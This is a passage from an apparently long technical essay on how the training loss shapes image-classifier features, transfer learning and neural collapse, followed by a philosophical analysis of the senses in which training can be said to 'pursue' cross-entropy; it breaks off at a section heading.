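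A new task may depend on differences between images of the same original class, which the original classifier doesn't need to distinguish. None of the classes in Stanford Cars matches an ImageNet class, so a classifier of car models has to use details that vary within ImageNet's broader classes. When a network makes the features of each class more alike, those details become small compared with everything else in the features. A new linear classifier could amplify them with large weights, but with limited training data it would amplify noise as well.

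Across the losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93. Losses differ in many ways, however, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied a single setting of one loss. Cosine softmax divides each cosine by a constant, the temperature, to get a logit:

| Temperature | ImageNet | Class separation | Birdsnap, frozen | Cars, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 57.2% | 62.9% |
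| 0.02 | 77.0% | 0.358 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| 0.03 | 77.5% | 0.475 | 53.7% | 51.8% |
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.562 | 50.3% | 45.1% |
| 0.06 | 77.5% | 0.693 | 43.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 35.5% | 25.7% |

From 0.04 upwards, ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on Cars fell by another 19 points. At 0.02, cosine softmax had the same ImageNet accuracy as plain cross-entropy, almost the same class separation and a similar result on Cars. Transfer therefore seems to depend more on class separation than on the choice of loss.

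The temperature has this effect because a higher one forces the features of a class's images to point in more similar directions. Suppose the features have a cosine of zero with the weights of every wrong class, and ignore the constants that the last layer adds to the logits. With 1,000 classes, giving the right class a probability of 0.9 requires a logit of log(9 × 999), or about 9.1. At a temperature of 0.01, a cosine of 0.09 is enough, so the features can lie 85 degrees away from the class's weights. At 0.08, the cosine has to be 0.73, which is an angle of 43 degrees.

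Plain cross-entropy has no such restriction. The network can reach the same probability by enlarging its features or its last-layer weights, without changing any angles. The growth in logit scale that makes networks overconfident may therefore also reduce the pressure to erase differences within a class. Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues describe the same freedom in *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026), but consider it a defect because it keeps the classes from separating fully. This freedom may not explain the results for every loss in the comparison. Label smoothing, for instance, also tightens clusters by favoring equal logits for all the wrong classes.

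### When tighter classes help

The Pets dataset is the exception, since most of the other losses matched or slightly beat plain cross-entropy on it. Of its 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes. Translating an ImageNet network's predictions directly into breeds gives 71.2% accuracy on Pets, while the same method gives 4.0% on Cars. Kornblith and colleagues also discarded the last layer and relearned the ImageNet classes from 40,000 new images. Features from plain cross-entropy did worst on this test, and features with greater class separation did much better. They conclude that the more separated features are overfitted to the original classes but not to the original images.

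Greater separation also accompanied better accuracy on unusual images of the same classes. On a set of sketches, accuracy was 21.8% with plain cross-entropy and 24.8% with cosine softmax. But accuracy can rise with little change in separation. Training on more heavily altered images raised the ImageNet accuracy of plain cross-entropy from 77.0% to 77.7%, while class separation went from 0.349 to 0.353.

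### Only the last layers differ

Kornblith and colleagues checked, layer by layer, whether images with similar features in one network also had similar features in another. Consistent differences between networks trained with different losses appeared only in the last third of the layers. In the final features, 92.8% of the values were nonzero under plain cross-entropy, compared with less than 25% under logit normalization, cosine softmax and squared error.

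When engineers retrain the whole network on the new task, these late layers change a great deal and most of the effect of the loss disappears. On Cars, the accuracy of networks first trained with squared error rose from 15.3% with frozen features to 91.4% with retraining, compared with 91.3% for plain cross-entropy. The best loss beat plain cross-entropy by 0.2 points on average, which was not statistically significant. Some differences remained on SUN397, a dataset of scenes, where retrained networks reached 63.4% after plain cross-entropy but 56.9% after cosine softmax.

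The comparison gives a reason not to assume that everything cross-entropy rewards beyond accuracy is harmful. Several of the alternatives limit the scale of the logits, and their frozen features were less useful on most tasks. The comparison does not isolate surplus pressure in the strict sense, because the networks still misclassified 6% to 8% of their training images and their training accuracy differed by up to two points. It also does not show that plain cross-entropy is the best loss for transfer, since cosine softmax at a temperature of 0.01 did better on both Cars and Birdsnap, although it lost 2.1 points on ImageNet.

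### Neural collapse

If training continues long enough, plain cross-entropy can also draw each class together. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens after a network has stopped making training errors. They found four changes, which they call neural collapse:

- The features of all the training images in a class converge to a single point, the class mean.
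- Measured from their common center, the class means become equally long, with equal angles between them that are as wide as possible.
- The last layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network comes to predict whichever class has the nearest mean.

With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means approaches −1/(C − 1). The means of three classes form an equilateral triangle, and the means of four form a regular tetrahedron. With 1,000 classes, the cosine is about −0.001, so the means are almost perpendicular.

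A simplified model helps explain the first change. Suppose training could choose each image's features freely, instead of computing them from the image, and a penalty discouraged long feature vectors. For a given last layer, an image's features would affect only its own loss and penalty, and the minimization problem would be the same for every image in a class. Under cross-entropy that problem has exactly one solution, so all the images in a class would end up with the same features. The model leaves out the difficulty of mapping different images to one point, but a large enough network can come close to that on its training data.

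Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of networks on seven image datasets for 300 to 350 epochs, without altering the images. Test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations between the epoch when training error reached about zero and the last epoch. The median change across all 21 was a gain of 0.35 points. They present this as a benefit of training through the collapse. However, they chose learning rates for the best test error in the last epoch, which favors that epoch in the comparison. Accuracy fell for two of the three ImageNet networks, in one case from 65.0% to 62.4%. The results also don't show that collapse caused the gains, because other things change late in training, including the boundary's distance from the training examples.

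### The same end state under different losses

*Are All Losses Created Equal* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2022) proved that label smoothing and focal loss have the same collapsed optimum as cross-entropy. Earlier work had shown this for squared error. The proof uses the simplified model with free features, and requires equally large classes, more features than classes, and penalties on the size of both the features and the last layer's weights. It works because, for a given average gap between the right logit and the wrong ones, cross-entropy, label smoothing and focal loss are each lowest when all the wrong logits are equal. Combined with the penalties, this leads to the symmetric arrangement of class means.

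Zhou and colleagues then trained wide networks on CIFAR-10 for 800 epochs with each of the four losses. Training accuracy reached 100%, every measure of collapse approached zero, and test accuracy was almost the same for all four. In smaller networks or shorter runs, accuracy differed noticeably between losses. They conclude that large networks trained for long enough learn essentially the same features of the training data under all four losses, up to rotation and scale.

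This need not contradict the ImageNet comparison, in which squared error and plain cross-entropy produced very different features, because the ImageNet networks were nowhere near collapse. Kornblith and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on held-out images was highest, after 146 to 196 epochs, and training accuracy had not exceeded 94% under any loss. One standard measure of collapse compares the variation within classes to the variation between them, and is zero at full collapse. It was 21.2 for plain cross-entropy, 9.0 for label smoothing and 2.7 for the logit penalty. More training was also not bringing the plain cross-entropy networks closer to collapse. Their class separation peaked at epoch 32 and then fell, while separation under the other losses leveled off or kept rising.

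Collapse is generally weak on difficult data. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that in Papyan and colleagues' experiments, the ratio of within-class to between-class variation was around 0.0001 on MNIST but stayed above 1 in the hardest ImageNet setting. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets within the usual number of training steps. The shared end state is therefore a poor guide to how losses differ in ordinary training runs. None of these studies trained ImageNet networks long enough to find out whether the differences between losses would eventually disappear.

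### Collapse on training images and on new ones

Even complete collapse on the training images would not determine how well the features transfer, because a new task involves new images. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) measured collapse on both training and test images. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the variation within each class appeared to converge to zero on the training images but not on the test images. They found a similar gap on every dataset they tried. Two networks could therefore place all their training images at the same points and still arrange new images differently.

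Collapse on new images would make features much less useful for some tasks. Hui and colleagues imagine a network trained to sort the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. If the network mapped every new image to one of two points, a classifier using those features could not tell apart the five classes at each point, so its accuracy on the original ten classes could not exceed 20%.

In a milder test of this, they trained a network to distinguish four kinds of animals from four kinds of vehicles and saved copies at different stages. They then retrained each copy to recognize all eight classes, using different images. Copies with more collapse on their original training images did worse on the new task, and a similar experiment with odd and even digits gave the same result. Retraining the whole network had mostly removed the disadvantage in the ImageNet comparison, but it did not do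 so here. The original task here had only two classes, so training on it rewarded keeping fine distinctions much less. The copies also differed in how long they had been trained, so the experiment can't separate the effect of collapse from other effects of long training.

### Later attempts to control collapse

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan tried to get the benefits of both kinds of features from one network in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025). They added a term to the loss that pushes each image's features away from those of its nearest neighbor, which counteracts collapse in the main part of the network. After that part, they placed two layers with fixed weights, designed to encourage collapse. On eight other datasets, the less collapsed features of one such network had an average transfer error of 41.9%, compared with 66.4% for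 the more collapsed features. The more collapsed features were better at detecting images from unfamiliar classes. At a setting that accepted 95% of familiar images, the network wrongly accepted 65.1% of unfamiliar images using the more collapsed features and 87.6% using the less collapsed ones.

Collapse may not account for the whole difference, because the collapsed features also came from later in the network. A further test changed only how the network normalizes values between layers. Replacing batch normalization with group normalization weakened collapse and cut the transfer error from 52.0% to 41.9%. A network without any of these controls had an error of 49.5%, so the added loss term and fixed layers improved transfer only when the normalization changed too. When Harun and colleagues compared losses within their design, the transfer error was 17.7 points lower with cross-entropy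 than with squared error. Their cross-entropy included label smoothing, so this comparison did not test the plain loss.

*MaxSup* (2025), which proposes a replacement for label smoothing, repeated part of the earlier ImageNet comparison. Label smoothing and a logit penalty again raised ImageNet accuracy but lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier on CIFAR-10. All the methods tested reduced variation within classes, and the proposed replacement reduced it the least.

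The strongest contrary evidence comes from Koromilas and colleagues, who fixed the length of both the features and the last layer's weights, as cosine softmax does, and compared each class's weights with every image in a batch. Their losses came within 5% of full collapse on the standard measures and improved transfer over cross-entropy by a relative 5.5% on average, which would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 63%. This is hard to reconcile with the poor transfer of cosine softmax in the earlier comparison. The choice of new tasks could matter, since greater separation helped in that comparison when the new task shared classes with the old one. The details of the new losses could also matter.

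In theory, collapse could also help transfer, because if new classes form tight clusters too, a few labeled examples are enough to locate each one. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) cites a 2022 result that collapse can extend to new images and new classes, but also a 2023 finding that partly preventing collapse during the original training improves transfer. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) suggests how both could be true. In networks trained without labels, it relates transfer from a few examples to low variation only in the directions that separate the new classes. Variation in other directions can remain, and a different task may need it. An overall measure such as class separation can't distinguish between the two kinds of variation.

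The optimizer also affects transfer. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) trained image networks with each optimizer, froze them and fitted linear classifiers to their features on four new tasks. The features learned with Muon transferred better. A difference in transfer between two networks can therefore come from the optimizer rather than the loss.

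## What it would mean for training to pursue a quantity

A claim that training pursues low cross-entropy could be about the training process or about the model it produces. The process is a program that repeatedly computes a loss and changes the weights. The model is the network with its final weights. An image classifier, for example, turns an image into logits, and the training program, which is separate from the classifier, computes the loss by comparing these logits with the label. After training, the weights stop changing and the classifier receives no labels, so it can't measure its cross-entropy or lower it.

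Evidence that training pursues low cross-entropy is not evidence that the model wants low cross-entropy. Breeders selected dachshunds for short legs, but this is no reason to think that dachshunds want short legs. A language model that makes plans might have goals of its own, but the evidence for them would have to come from what the model computes and does.

Even when applied only to the training process, "pursue" has at least four senses. In the gradient sense, training pursues the quantity whose gradient the update rule computes. In the end-state sense, it pursues the condition it keeps approaching from different starting points and after disturbances. In the selection sense, it pursues the property that explains why one candidate survives rather than another. In the purpose sense, it pursues what the people running it want.

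### Three procedures to compare

The senses give different answers for different ways of training, and three procedures bring out the differences:

- Full descent runs gradient descent on the training cross-entropy without ever stopping.
- Checkpoint choice runs the same descent for a limited time and saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, after each epoch. It then delivers the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on validation data.
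- Random search repeatedly draws new weights at random and measures their accuracy on the training data. It replaces its current weights only if the new ones are more accurate.

Random search is far too slow for real networks. If each random classifier had an independent one-in-two chance of being right on each of 50 examples, the search would need about 10¹⁵ draws on average to find one that got all 50 right. Random search is still a useful comparison because it doesn't use cross-entropy.

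### The quantity behind each update

Full descent and checkpoint choice both pursue training cross-entropy in the gradient sense. Checkpoint choice also measures validation accuracy but never uses it in an update. Random search computes no gradient, so it pursues nothing in this sense, even though it makes its classifier more accurate.

Anyone who can read the training program can find out which quantity training pursues, and changing the program can change that quantity. With label smoothing, for example, it is the smoothed loss. The answer is slightly ambiguous because different quantities can have gradients that point in the same direction. The gradient of perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by the perplexity. Descent on either quantity therefore moves the weights in the same direction at each point, and only the step length differs.

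Computing a quantity's gradient doesn't guarantee that the quantity falls. Suppose a program trains a single weight w with loss w²/2, so the gradient is w, and each step subtracts 2.5 times the gradient from w. If w starts at 1, it goes to −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.375, and the loss rises from 0.5 to about 5.7. The program still counts as pursuing a low loss in the gradient sense, even though its steps increase the loss.

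### The end that training keeps approaching

The end-state sense concerns where a process goes. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), an early paper in what became cybernetics, defines a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. By this definition, a clock has no goal, even though people build it for a purpose, because its movement does not tend towards any final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target does have a goal. The paper reserves the word "teleological" for behavior under negative feedback, in which the object corrects its course according to how far it still is from the goal.

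Gradient descent on cross-entropy fits this description closely, because the remaining gap between the predicted probabilities and the targets determines each correction. It can also fail in the way Rosenblueth and colleagues describe for a machine that steers towards a moving light. The machine overshoots, turns back too hard and swings more and more widely until it misses, and the weight in the last example overshoots in the same way.

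Later philosophers turned the idea into a test, which *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) summarizes. A system is "plastic" if it achieves an outcome from different starting positions or by different routes, and "persistent" if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome.

Full descent passes both parts of this test for low cross-entropy, at least in simple cases. Suppose there is a single training example whose margin equals a single weight, and descent takes steps of size 1. Changing the weight from 10 to −3 makes the classifier get the example wrong, but four steps later the weight is positive again. Halving the weight from 10 to 5 leaves the prediction correct, yet descent still restores the weight to 10 in about 22,000 steps. Random search would correct the first disturbance, since almost any positive weight it drew would be more accurate than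 −3. It would not reverse the second, because no new weight could improve on perfect accuracy. Random search therefore keeps returning to high training accuracy, but not to low cross-entropy.

When people choose a checkpoint by its validation accuracy, whether training pursues that accuracy depends on whether the choice counts as part of training. The weights keep moving towards low training cross-entropy, as in full descent. But if validation accuracy peaks and then declines, people keep an earlier checkpoint, even though a later one has a lower training loss. The network they keep therefore tends towards high validation accuracy, as far as the run's checkpoints allow. Validation accuracy affects the descent itself only if people also use it to adjust the settings of later runs.

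The test is easy to pass. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau points out that a marble in a bowl passes it, since the marble reaches the bottom from any side and returns there after a push, yet nobody thinks the marble has a goal. Ernest Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that independent variables govern the system. Bedau replies with a pendulum whose steel bob hangs above a magnet. Gravity and magnetism are independent and both pull the bob back, but adding a magnet doesn't give a pendulum a goal. Gradient descent differs from the marble because the program computes an error and uses it to make corrections. That makes it similar to a thermostat, which is still far from having desires.

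### Ends that are never reached

The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that accounts of this kind have trouble with failure. If observers identify a goal by watching a system reach it, they cannot identify a goal that the system never reaches. In *Function and Teleology*, Garson traces the objection to Scheffler's late-1950s article *Thoughts on teleology*.

Full descent on separable data seems to be a case of this kind, since no finite weights bring cross-entropy to exactly zero. Strictly, then, it lacks the final condition that the 1943 definition requires. But according to Bedau, the traditional account only requires a system to oscillate around its goal or approach it asymptotically. Full descent approaches zero loss asymptotically. The objection is stronger against a run that makes no progress, such as the one with the growing weight. That run has no goal in the end-state sense,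 and only the gradient sense still applies.

Scheffler's other objection, which Tugby quotes from a 1963 book, is the "difficulty of multiple goals". Suppose a cat crouches in front of a mousehole, but no mouse comes out. The cat could be trying to catch a mouse or some other animal, and its crouching fits either goal. The fact that it would have chased a mouse if one had appeared doesn't settle the question, because it would also have gone after a bowl of cream, and cream was not the reason it was crouching there.

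A related problem is that a successful training run approaches several outcomes at once. As full descent continues on separable data, cross-entropy falls towards zero, confidence on the training examples rises towards 1, and the weights grow without limit. An observer who saw only this run could take any of these to be what training pursues.

Gradient descent reduces large logits and high confidence when they conflict with low cross-entropy. In the earlier example of an input with eight A labels and two B labels, the loss is lowest when the logit of A exceeds that of B by log 4, or about 1.39. If someone sets the gap to 3, descent shrinks it toward log 4, and the logits and the confidence in A fall along with the loss.

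Tests of this kind can still mislead. Tugby describes a bird of prey that tries to kill but only ever wounds, so wounding looks like its goal. Similarly, in single-precision training, rounding errors prevent further increases in the correct class's logit once the margin reaches about 16.6, so an observer might conclude that training aims for a margin of 16.6. The natural remedy is to define the goal by what the system would do if nothing interfered, but Tugby warns that this definition becomes trivial if "interference" just means whatever prevents the outcome.

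Training is easier to examine than a cat or a bird, because anyone with the code can see how it works. The condition "in exact arithmetic" isn't trivial, because it rules out rounding errors without specifying the outcome. Wimsatt (2022) says in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’* that Scheffler and other critics mainly objected to judging the system by its behavior alone, as a black box. The gradient sense instead depends only on the mechanism. When several ends fit a run equally well, we can usually tell from the update rule which of them is producing the corrections.

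### What a procedure selects for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a throbbing sound. In the view Garson calls etiological, pumping is the heart's function and the sound is a side effect, because natural selection favored hearts for pumping. The selection sense applies this distinction to training.

The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the difference between "selection for" and "selection of" in 1984 with a child's toy, in a passage that the blog Hodges' Model (2017) reproduces. The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of discs whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. Shaking the cylinder sorts the balls by size, and the smallest fall to the bottom. All the smallest balls happen to be black, so the shaking also sorts them by color. Sober says that the toy selects for small balls but not for black ones, although there was selection of both. "Selection for" identifies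 the cause, while "selection of" covers everything that comes along with it. If the balls were repainted, a small pink ball would still reach the bottom and a large black one would not.

Living things have the same kind of linked properties. *From Toys to Games* uses Sober's toy to explain how two linked traits can evolve in parallel when only one of them affects survival and reproduction.

Random search works much like the toy. It selects for training accuracy, and any other property of the surviving classifier is a by-product. That includes low cross-entropy, which accurate classifiers often have. In the earlier comparison of two classifiers on ten examples, random search would keep the one that gets all ten right, although its cross-entropy is more than twice that of the classifier with one mistake.

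Choosing a checkpoint by validation accuracy selects for that accuracy, but only among the networks that gradient descent has produced. Of the six epochs that Soudry and colleagues reported for their CIFAR-10 run, epoch 4,000 has the best validation accuracy and epoch 50 has the best validation cross-entropy. The network from epoch 4,000 also has the largest last-layer weights, the lowest training loss and the highest validation loss of the six. Selecting for validation accuracy brings in these other properties only because the most accurate network happens to have them, just as selecting for small size brought in the color black.

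If full descent had stopped at epoch 4,000, it would have produced the same network as checkpoint choice, so we can't tell from the finished weights what the procedure selected for. That depends on what the procedure would have done if the properties had belonged to different networks. In one of the ImageNet runs by Papyan and colleagues, accuracy on new images fell late in training, so checkpoint choice would probably have produced an earlier network than full descent.

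Whether full descent selects for anything depends partly on how selection is defined. In the toy and in random search, there are several candidates and only some are kept. Descent turns one set of weights into one new set at each step, so under a strict definition it selects for nothing. Under a looser definition, each step selects among all the small changes it could make to the weights, favoring the direction that lowers training cross-entropy fastest. In that sense descent selects for lower training cross-entropy, and any gain in accuracy is a byproduct.

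The looser reading also gives a fuller account of checkpoint choice. Picking the best of 100 checkpoints can explain why the procedure delivered that one rather than another, but it takes descent on cross-entropy to explain why all 100 are far more accurate than a network with random weights.

### What the people running it want

In the purpose sense, whether training pursues a quantity depends on people's intentions, which the program doesn't determine. Two teams could run identical code on identical data, one to sort photographs as accurately as possible and the other to estimate the probability of rain. The first would use cross-entropy as a surrogate for accuracy, while the second would want good probabilities, which cross-entropy measures directly. Both teams probably care less about the training data than about predicting well on new examples, which none of the three procedures measures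 during an update.

The procedure can still be evidence of a purpose. A team that picks its checkpoint by validation accuracy probably wants accuracy, especially if it accepts a rise in validation cross-entropy to get it. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the team might report accuracy out of habit or because a competition requires it.

A machine can also do something other than what people want from it. Tugby cites a 1950 paper by Rosenblueth and Wiener, who point out that a weapon could be organized to kill innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intentions. In a milder case, designers want a classifier to recognize birds, but training produces one that relies on the background in the photographs.

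### Where the senses agree and where they part

| Sense | Full descent | Checkpoint choice | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Training cross-entropy | Training cross-entropy | Nothing |
| End state | Training cross-entropy | Training cross-entropy for the weights, validation accuracy for the delivered network | Training accuracy |
| Selection | Nothing on a strict reading, training cross-entropy on a loose one | Validation accuracy among the checkpoints | Training accuracy |
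| Purpose | Depends on the people | Depends on the people, probably accuracy on new examples | Depends on the people, probably accuracy on new examples |

All four senses can agree. If a team runs full descent just to see how low the training loss will go, then training pursues low training cross-entropy in every sense, on the loose reading of selection. With random search, training pursues training accuracy in the end-state and selection senses, the gradient sense doesn't apply, and the purpose is probably accuracy on examples not used in the search.

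The senses of "pursue" differ most for checkpoint choice, which is also the closest of the three procedures to ordinary practice. Its updates lower training cross-entropy, its final step selects a checkpoint for validation accuracy, and the people running it probably want accuracy on new examples. If one person says this procedure "really" pursues cross-entropy and another says it "really" pursues accuracy, they may agree on every fact about it, and they disagree only if they mean the same thing by "pursue".

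Continued logit growth is good evidence about the end state that gradient descent approaches, because the logits keep growing when training accuracy can no longer improve. It is weak evidence of what the people running the training want, since they may not mind the growth.

### Thermostats, sieves and agents

Three of the senses don't require an agent. A program can compute a gradient without wanting anything, a thermostat keeps returning a room to the same temperature, and Sober's toy is a kind of sieve. The purpose sense requires agents, but they are the people who run the training.

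A stronger claim would be that the training process itself acts like an agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This works well for a chess program, because someone who knows nothing about its code can still expect it to protect its queen. Describing a thermostat as wanting the room at 20 degrees and believing that it is at 18 adds almost nothing to knowing how the thermostat works.

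The intentional stance makes some wrong predictions about gradient descent. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* starts from the idea that a thinking system does what it thinks will bring about what it wants. Suppose an agent wanted low cross-entropy in the example with one weight, and the weight stood at 10. Doubling the weight would cut the loss from about 0.00005 to 0.000000002, so an agent that understood the problem would double it at once. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 adds about 0.00005 to the weight on its first step and needs nearly 500 million steps to reach 20. It doesn't look for a better route, and it has nothing like a belief about the effects of larger changes, though one could say that the gradient gives it a belief about the effects of very small ones.

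The stance is no more useful for claims about what a trained image classifier wants. We can describe its output by saying that it "believes" a photograph shows a dog, but adding that it "wants" low cross-entropy doesn't help us predict anything more, because the classifier produces the same logits either way.

The intentional stance works well when applied to the people running the training. If a team wants accurate classifiers and believes that cross-entropy is a good way to get them, we can predict that the team will switch to another loss if it gives more accurate ones. We could not make that prediction from the update rule.

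## Whether the pressures show that training pursues cross-entropy

Surplus pressures keep changing a network after its training accuracy has stopped improving. That looks like evidence that training was never after accuracy in the first place. As an argument:

1. Cross-entropy and accuracy sometimes favor different changes to a classifier.
2. When they do, training follows cross-entropy.
3. When two quantities favor different changes, a process pursues the one it follows.
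4. Therefore, training pursues cross-entropy.

"Pursues" here could refer to the gradient used in each update, the end state that training keeps approaching, the property training selects for, or the purpose of the people running it.

### Ties and real conflicts

By definition, a surplus pressure leaves training accuracy unchanged. A process that put accuracy first and used cross-entropy only to break ties would therefore widen the same margins. Ruling out such a process requires a case in which training gives up accuracy to lower cross-entropy.

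It is easy to construct a case where training lowers both cross-entropy and accuracy. Take a classifier with one weight w and three training examples, with values 1, 1 and −10 after the usual sign flip, so that each margin is w times the example's value. Any positive weight classifies two examples correctly, and any negative weight only one. If w starts at 1, training accuracy is 67% and the average cross-entropy is 3.54, nearly all of it from the third example. Gradient descent with small steps moves w below zero, and it settles at about −0.21. The average cross-entropy there is 0.57, but accuracy has fallen to 33%.

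The conflict arises because one weight can't fit all three examples. If a network can fit all its training data, any conflict is temporary, since every prediction is right once the summed cross-entropy is below 0.693. Most experiments on surplus pressure use such networks, so they mainly show that training follows cross-entropy when accuracy is the same either way.

### A program that never computes accuracy

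A standard training program uses the gradient of cross-entropy to update the model, never accuracy. This is enough to establish that training pursues cross-entropy in the gradient sense, so logit growth and overconfidence provide no further evidence for it.

But a program can also train a network on correctness. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two approaches on ImageNet. One ResNet-50 was trained to minimize cross-entropy. Another sampled a class from its predicted probabilities and received a reward of 1 if the class was right and 0 otherwise. Its average reward equals p, the probability it gives the right class, so this method (REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning) maximizes the accuracy of sampled answers. The cross-entropy network improved steadily, while the REINFORCE network made little progress even with a very large number of samples per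 image.

The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, which makes the two pushes on the right logit very different when p is small:

| Probability of the right class | Push from cross-entropy, 1 − p | Push from sampled accuracy, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

An untrained network with 1,000 classes gives the right one a probability of about 0.001. The gradient from sampled accuracy is then about a thousand times weaker than the gradient from cross-entropy, and 100 samples will usually include no right answers. The choice between cross-entropy and correctness therefore affects training in ways that nobody could learn just by checking which one the program uses.

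The table also weakens endless logit growth as evidence for the argument. At high probabilities the two pushes are almost equal, and neither reaches zero at finite logits. A network trained only for sampled accuracy would therefore also keep enlarging its logits after its highest-scoring class was right on every example. The growth counts against the idea that training pursues ordinary accuracy, but it doesn't show that training pursues cross-entropy instead.

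Cross-entropy is itself a combination of sampled error rates. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* uses the expansion

−log p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

where (1 − p)^k is the chance that k sampled answers are all wrong. At p = 0.5, the first four terms are 0.5, 0.125, 0.042 and 0.016, and the full sum is 0.693. Training for sampled accuracy keeps only the first term. The later terms matter most when right answers are rare. Chen and colleagues treat minimizing cross-entropy as equivalent to maximizing single-sample accuracy on the training set. That is true of the final goal if the model can reach p = 1 on every example, but until then the two objectives give different weights to easy and hard examples.

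### Accuracy on new examples

The first premise holds if "accuracy" means accuracy on the training data. But people usually want accuracy on new examples, which surplus pressure can improve. Late in the CIFAR-10 run, it may have produced a slight improvement of this kind. Such cases can't support the argument, because the same change improves both cross-entropy and accuracy on new examples.

In other cases they clearly favor different changes. Scaling the logits kept networks from learning the rule in the arithmetic tasks, fitting noisy labels raised test error, and repeated fine-tuning left a language model with fewer correct answers among thousands of samples. Small differences in the setup can change the outcome. Prieto and colleagues normally gave their networks each number as a list of 113 entries, all zero except one. When they used a random string of 14 binary digits for each number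 instead, the sums became harder to memorize, and training and test accuracy rose together without weight decay. The task and the loss were the same, so whether cross-entropy harms generalization on these sums depends on how the numbers are represented.

The first premise is only about what sometimes happens, so the harmful cases are enough to support it. They are also better evidence for the argument than the helpful ones. No update uses the test data, so a gain in test accuracy is a by-product of lowering the training loss. When lowering the training loss reduces test accuracy instead, the updates continue to lower the loss unless someone intervenes.

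### What the optimizer adds

Cross-entropy explains why training keeps lowering the loss, but it doesn't fully explain which boundary training reaches, since gradient descent, Adam and Muon can favor different ones on the same data. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows a similar effect with squared error. Nine optimizers had to reconstruct a 40-by-40 matrix from measurements that infinitely many matrices would fit. All nine fitted the measurements almost perfectly, with a loss below 10⁻⁷, but some came closer to the original matrix than others. At their best learning rates, gradient descent and three related optimizers each had a relative error of at most 0.3. Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 across learning rates that differed by a factor of up to 100.

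Random noise can also pull training away from the minimum of its loss. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, which adds noise to every step. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, modeled this process and proved that in the long run it minimizes the average of some quantity, minus a term that rewards spread in the weights. This quantity equals the training loss only if the noise is equally strong in every direction. In the networks they measured, the noise acted in only about 1% of the directions. Their proof assumes that the weights settle into a stable pattern of fluctuation, so it fits runs with weight decay better than runs on separable data in which the weights grow forever.

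Barron and colleagues found that, with weight decay, Adam's constant ε determined how far the margins grew, so even a minor optimizer setting can change where training ends.

None of these influences is accuracy, however, so the second premise holds if it means only that training follows cross-entropy rather than training accuracy. It would be false as a claim that cross-entropy alone determines where training ends up.

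### Different quantities with the same path

The third premise assumes that the evidence points to one quantity. But even a complete record of the path that training takes may fit many. Let L(θ) be the total training cross-entropy at weights θ, and let f be any function with a positive slope at every value that L takes. By the chain rule,

∇f(L(θ)) = f′(L(θ)) ∇L(θ)

Since f′(L(θ)) is a positive number, the two gradients point in the same direction. Continuous gradient descent, with infinitely small steps, moves the weights according to

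dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) for the original loss, and

dθ/dt = −f′(L(θ)) ∇L(θ) for the transformed one.

Now measure the second run with a clock τ that advances at the rate dτ/dt = f′(L(θ)). Dividing the second equation by this rate gives

dθ/dτ = −∇L(θ)

which is the first equation again. From the same starting point, both runs pass through the same weights in the same order, and only their speeds differ. Minimizing L² slows the run down as the loss falls, because f′ = 2L. Minimizing log L speeds it up, because f′ = 1/L. Singh proves a general version of this result and notes that conclusions about the path carry over from one run to the other, while conclusions about speed do not.

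An observer who saw only the path could not tell whether training was minimizing L, L² or log L. These are effectively the same goal, because all three rank any two settings of the weights in the same order. Similarly, the shortest route home is also the route with the smallest squared length. The derivation therefore leads to the less specific conclusion that training pursues a lower total cross-entropy, on no particular scale.

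The result depends on applying f to the total loss rather than to each example's loss. Suppose two examples have losses of 0.1 and 2. Squaring their total multiplies both examples' gradients by 4.2. Squaring each loss separately multiplies the first gradient by 0.2 and the second by 4, which generally changes the direction of the step. Focal loss and the error rate of sampled answers are increasing functions of each example's cross-entropy, so training on them can follow a different path from training on cross-entropy.

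Davis and Recht (2025) reach a similar conclusion about language models in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*. They show that several popular reinforcement-learning methods maximize some increasing function of the chance of a right answer, averaged over the questions. Maximizing any of these functions is the same problem if there is only one question. With several questions, the practical effect of choosing one function over another is hard to predict, although a flexible enough model would have the same best solution under all of them.

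### Finite steps

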